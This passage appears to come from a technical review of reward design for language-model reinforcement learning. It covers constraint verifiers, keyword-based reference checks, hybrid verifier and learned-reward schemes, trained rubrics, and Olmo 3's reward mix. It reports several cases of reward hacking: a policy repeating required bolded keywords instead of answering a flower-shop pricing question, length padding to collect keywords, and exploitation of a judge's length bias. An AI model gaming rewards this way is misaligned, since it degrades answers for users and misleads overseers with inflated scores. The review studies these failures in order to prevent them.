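One request can fall into several rows. For example, a program can check the length of a condolence letter but not its kindness. *VerIF* (2025) therefore combines code with a language model to check constraints on length, keywords, format, content and style. Removing the language model's checks lowered the trained policy's score on CFBench, a broad test of constraint following, from 72 to 59. Removing the code checks changed the score by no more than two points.

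### Constraints that crowd out the answer

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied what happens when constraints supply the whole reward. The standard test, IFEval, has only 25 kinds of constraint, and even some models with 2 billion parameters score above 80% on it. They wrote 58 new kinds of constraint for a benchmark called IFBench, on which leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50%.

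They also wrote 29 kinds of constraint for training, combined them with IFEval's, and used GRPO to reward responses that met them. This raised scores on both benchmarks, and training on a wider variety of constraints helped the models meet unfamiliar ones. But the models began to neglect the request itself. One prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and the response had to include at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, the word "interview" five times, and four other keywords. The trained model kept repeating the required words in bold and never discussed the price.

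The verifier made no mistake in this case. Its reward simply left out whether the response answered the question. To put that back, Pyatkin and colleagues added a learned preference model. If $V$ is the reward for meeting the constraints and $S$ is the preference model's score, the combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

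The threshold of 7 is close to the preference model's average score. With one constraint worth 1 point, a response that meets the constraint earns 2 if it scores above 7 and 0.5 if it doesn't. A response that misses the constraint earns nothing, even if it is otherwise excellent. Because the preference score only has to exceed 7, the policy gains nothing by raising it further, which removes much of the incentive to exploit the preference model.

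| Training of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint reward alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint and preference rewards | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The preference reward recovered 84% of the loss on AlpacaEval, which measures general answer quality. However, the model kept only about a quarter of its gain on IFBench. The preference reward therefore corrected the model's neglect of the request but did not help it follow unfamiliar constraints. Different training settings could explain some of the lost gain, since the combined run lasted 1,100 steps and used half as many responses per prompt.

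### Turning a reference answer into checks

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVRR, a method meant to train models on open-ended writing without a learned reward. It needs good example answers to each prompt. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that a response must address and picks short keywords for each point from the example, which make up about 15% of the text. GPT-4o-mini also writes small Python functions that check style, such as length and formatting, and gives each one a weight. During training, a program averages the content and style scores, so there is no judge model for the policy to exploit.

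The content score depends on the order of the keywords. For each key point, the program finds the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in the example and the response, then computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{length of that series}}{\max(\text{keywords in the example},\ \text{keywords in the response})}$$

Suppose the example on the swollen calf uses "clot", "urgent" and "ultrasound" in that order. A response that uses each word once in the same order scores 3/3. A response that repeats the whole list three times contains nine keywords and scores 3/9. This penalty for repetition was necessary. When Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded the share of keywords present anywhere in the response, the policy wrote very long answers to include more of them, and its average benchmark score fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

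Keywords can't capture meaning, though. "A clot is unlikely, so you need neither urgent care nor an ultrasound" also scores 3/3. The program would accept this dangerous answer every time, and training reinforces persistent false positives like this one.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 prompts and compared RLVRR with several alternatives. The learned reward model was a leading 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. The table gives averages over five benchmarks of open-ended requests.

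| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Imitating the example answers | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Learned reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR also scored 2.7 and 1.9 points higher than the learned reward model when training started from instruction-tuned models. It added 0.7% to the time per step, compared with 8.3% for the reward model.

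For the pretrained models, most of RLVRR's advantage over the learned reward model came from the instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and FollowBench. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.6 and 5.6 points higher on these, but only 0.8 higher on AlpacaEval and 1.4 higher on Arena-Hard, which measure overall preference. RLVRR also had example answers, which the reward model did not. When the examples came from Llama 3 70B instead of GPT-4o-mini, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 28.9, about the same as with the learned reward model. The results show that a good reference answer can replace a learned reward for much ordinary writing, but they are weaker evidence about requests for which a good response may look nothing like the example.

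### Letting a verifier bound a learned score

A learned score can help on questions with definite answers when the rule-based matcher is too strict. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hybrid Reinforcement* on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to match. Their best rule-based matcher accepted no wrong answers but missed 32% of the correct ones. A learned reward model for mathematics, with a low pass mark, missed only 8% of correct answers but accepted 46% of wrong ones.

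Their method, HERO, lets the matcher decide which group a response belongs to and the learned model rank responses within that group. If $s$ is the learned score, scaled from 0 to 1 within the group, the reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the matcher rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta s & \text{if the matcher accepts it} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones receive between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose the learned model gives three rejected answers raw scores of 8, 5 and 2, and the only accepted answer a 2. The rejected answers then receive 0.05, 0 and −0.05, while the accepted one receives 0.95. Even if the policy exploits the learned model, a rejected answer cannot receive a higher reward than an accepted one. HERO also gives up to twice the normal weight to prompts on which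 the learned scores vary most.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 problems that were either easy or hard to verify. They tested it on four benchmarks with answers that are easy to match and two with answers that are harder to match. For those two, GPT-4o compared the response with the correct answer.

| Reward | Easy training, easy tests | Easy training, hard tests | Hard training, easy tests | Hard training, hard tests |
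|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 48.2 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Learned reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Rule-based matcher | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

When the model trained on easily verified problems, HERO beat the matcher by 3.7 points on the easy tests and 9.2 on the hard ones. When it trained on hard-to-verify problems, the matcher alone left it slightly worse on the easy tests than before training. HERO did much better, but it beat the learned reward alone by less than 3 points on either set of tests. A verifier that rejects nearly everything can't add much to a learned reward. For a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO's lead over the better single reward was instead larger after training on the hard problems.

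GRPO's original rescaling undoes the bound on the learned score when all the responses to a prompt have the same verdict, because it stretches the narrow range back to full size. If the matcher rejects every response, the learned model alone determines which ones training reinforces. Much of HERO's benefit also comes from such cases, because some rejected answers are correct or nearly correct. Ranking only the rejected answers raised the score on the hard tests from 62.2 to 68.4, while ranking only the accepted ones raised it to 65.2. Widening the learned score's range from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the score on the easy tests from 62.0 to 59.4, the same as with no learned score.

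*BaseReward* (2025) combines the two sources more loosely to train a model that handles images and text. A response that matches the reference answer earns 1, and any other response earns its learned score, mapped to a value between 0 and 1. A wrong answer that the learned model scores highly can therefore earn almost as much as a right one. Even so, the combination beat the rule alone on all nine measures reported, by 0.6 to 7.6 points.

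These hybrids still need a correct answer to match, so neither method extends to tasks without one, such as writing a letter of condolence. In HERO, "hard to verify" means that a program has difficulty parsing the answer.

### Preferences inside a rubric

When only judgement can assess a response, some recent methods train the rubric itself on preferences, so a written rubric is not always an alternative to a learned preference model. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which trains two copies of Qwen3-8B. A rubric generator reads the prompt and writes criteria, and a judge uses those criteria to choose between two responses. Both models earn a reward of 1 when the judge picks the response that the dataset marks as preferred. Training alternates between the two models,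 starting with the judge, and keeps one fixed while it improves the other.

In one test, judge models compared two responses to the question of whether a thumb war is violent. One response discusses the horrors of armed conflict, and the other explains that a thumb war is a harmless game. Two judge models failed to pick the second response. Rubric-ARM's generator wrote a requirement that the response directly address thumb wars, and its judge then chose correctly.

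Rubric-ARM is in effect a preference model that writes out its reasons. Averaged over ten scores from reward-model benchmarks, it agreed with the preferred answer 74.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the same Qwen model without this training. It also worked better than learned reward models for training other models. When Rubric-ARM ranked the responses for DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.8 on Arena-Hard and 47.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 55.1 and 44.8 when Skywork ranked them. Fixed checklists had done worse than Skywork on both benchmarks, so learning from preferences closed that gap.

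Training a rubric generator on preference labels also brings back the weaknesses of preference data. The generator earns reward for any criterion that helps the judge predict the label, whether or not the criterion describes good work. If the preferred responses tend to be long, the generator earns reward for writing "explains the subject thoroughly", even for users who want a short answer. Developers can at least read such a criterion, but they can't read a bias inside an ordinary reward model.

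The policy can then exploit whatever the two models have learned. In reinforcement learning with Rubric-ARM, the judge compares each response with the current policy's most likely response, in both orders. A response earns 1 for winning both times and 0.5 for winning once. The reward cannot exceed 1, but the response to beat improves along with the policy, so a judge that slightly favours longer answers would keep rewarding a little more length at every stage. Xu and colleagues' results are compatible with some exploitation of this kind, since the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 22.7 points, but by only 8.6 after a correction for length.

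*MetaRubric* (October 2026) instead adjusts the wording and weights of existing criteria while the policy trains, without using preference labels. It is motivated by the problem that judges tend to credit responses for things they didn't do. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The judge gives the response credit even though it only notes that guidelines differ.

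To measure the habit, the researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82% of them, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 70%. *MetaRubric* therefore asks the judge for three scores on each criterion and counts only the lowest:

$$\rho = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

Coverage measures whether the required content is present, and support measures whether evidence backs it. The reward also includes multiple-choice questions that a small language model must answer using only the policy's response. A program can mark those answers, although another model wrote the questions.

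At the end of each stage, the method gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average. If $L_g$ is the failure rate for group $g$ and $\bar L$ is the average, the method multiplies the group's weight by $\exp(\eta(L_g - \bar L))$, within limits that keep essential criteria above optional ones. With $\eta = 0.5$, a group's weight rises by about 10% if it fails 60% of the time and the average is 40%. A language model also rewrites unclear criteria. The method accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with a panel of judges on held-out responses and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed.

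On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with fixed answers, accuracy was 6 to 20 points higher with *MetaRubric* than with ordinary GRPO and a fixed judge. But the best of the other training algorithms tested came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of *MetaRubric* without an adaptive rubric. On the hard part of HealthBench, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.0 with *MetaRubric* and 13.3 with one of those algorithms. Every result comes from a single run, and all the tasks are medical.

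A new policy trained on only the final rubric scored 9.0 on the same HealthBench test, below the 10.6 from ordinary GRPO with the original criteria. The researchers suggest that the sequence of changes matters because each revision responds to the policy's errors at the time. But revising the rubric this way also ties the reward to the models that approve the revisions. If the policy finds an error that the judge and the panel share, nothing in the method prompts a correction, and the three scores add little protection when the same misreading inflates all of them.

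### Rewards for conversation in current models

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found that models trained to reason about mathematics did poorly on chat and creative writing. They then trained models to reason before answering 7,500 ordinary user requests, with a learned preference model as the reward. These models beat mathematics-trained models of similar size by 10 to 25 points on average. The comparison shows that conversation needs its own training, but not that the reward had to come from a preference model, because the mathematics models had not trained on the same requests.

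Developers of large open models combine rules with learned rewards. For general tasks, *GLM-4.5* (2025) lists rules, a trained reward model and a critique model, with feedback from both people and AI. *GLM-5* (2026) describes using rules with two kinds of learned reward. It reports that outcome reward models score more consistently, but generative reward models, which write an evaluation, are harder to hack. The developers also use expert human responses as examples of style, because training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose and formulaic answers. DeepSeek-R1's developers had used preference rewards only near the end of training because they were concerned about reward hacking.

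*Olmo 3* (2025) reports the number of reinforcement learning prompts for each task, which is enough to estimate how much of the training depends on judgement. The Allen Institute for AI released two main versions, one that reasons at length (Think) and one that answers directly (Instruct). The table gives each task's share of the prompts, calculated from those counts.

| Task | Source of reward | Think | Instruct |
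|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Program compares the answer with a reference | 29% | 37% |
| Code | Test cases | 22% | 12% |
| Instructions with constraints | Program checks every constraint | 29% | 22% |
| General chat | Language model gives a score from 0 to 1 | 20% | 29% |

The judge for chat is Qwen3 32B, a general model that was not trained to predict preferences. For many chat prompts, it can compare the response with a reference answer. Only the prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, appear to lack one, and they make up about 7% of the Think prompts and 11% of the Instruct prompts. By this count, a program supplies the reward for at least 70% of prompts, and the judge scores roughly a tenth or less without a reference. The shares of computing power may differ, because responses to different tasks vary in length.

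The count also leaves out an earlier DPO stage, in which the developers paired responses from a strong model with responses from a much weaker one and trained Olmo to prefer the stronger model's. This teaches a preference without a learned reward model or a person choosing between responses.

A small share of judged prompts may not protect conversational quality during a long run. Olmo's developers reported that dropping the KL penalty did not lead to overoptimization. They later extended the 32-billion-parameter Think model's training from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Its IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its AlpacaEval score, which had been 78.6 before reinforcement learning, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Pyatkin and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff when the reward came only from constraints. Olmo's policy may also have learned to score well with its chat judge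 in ways that AlpacaEval's judge did not reward, and the benchmark scores alone can't separate this effect from that of training on constraints.
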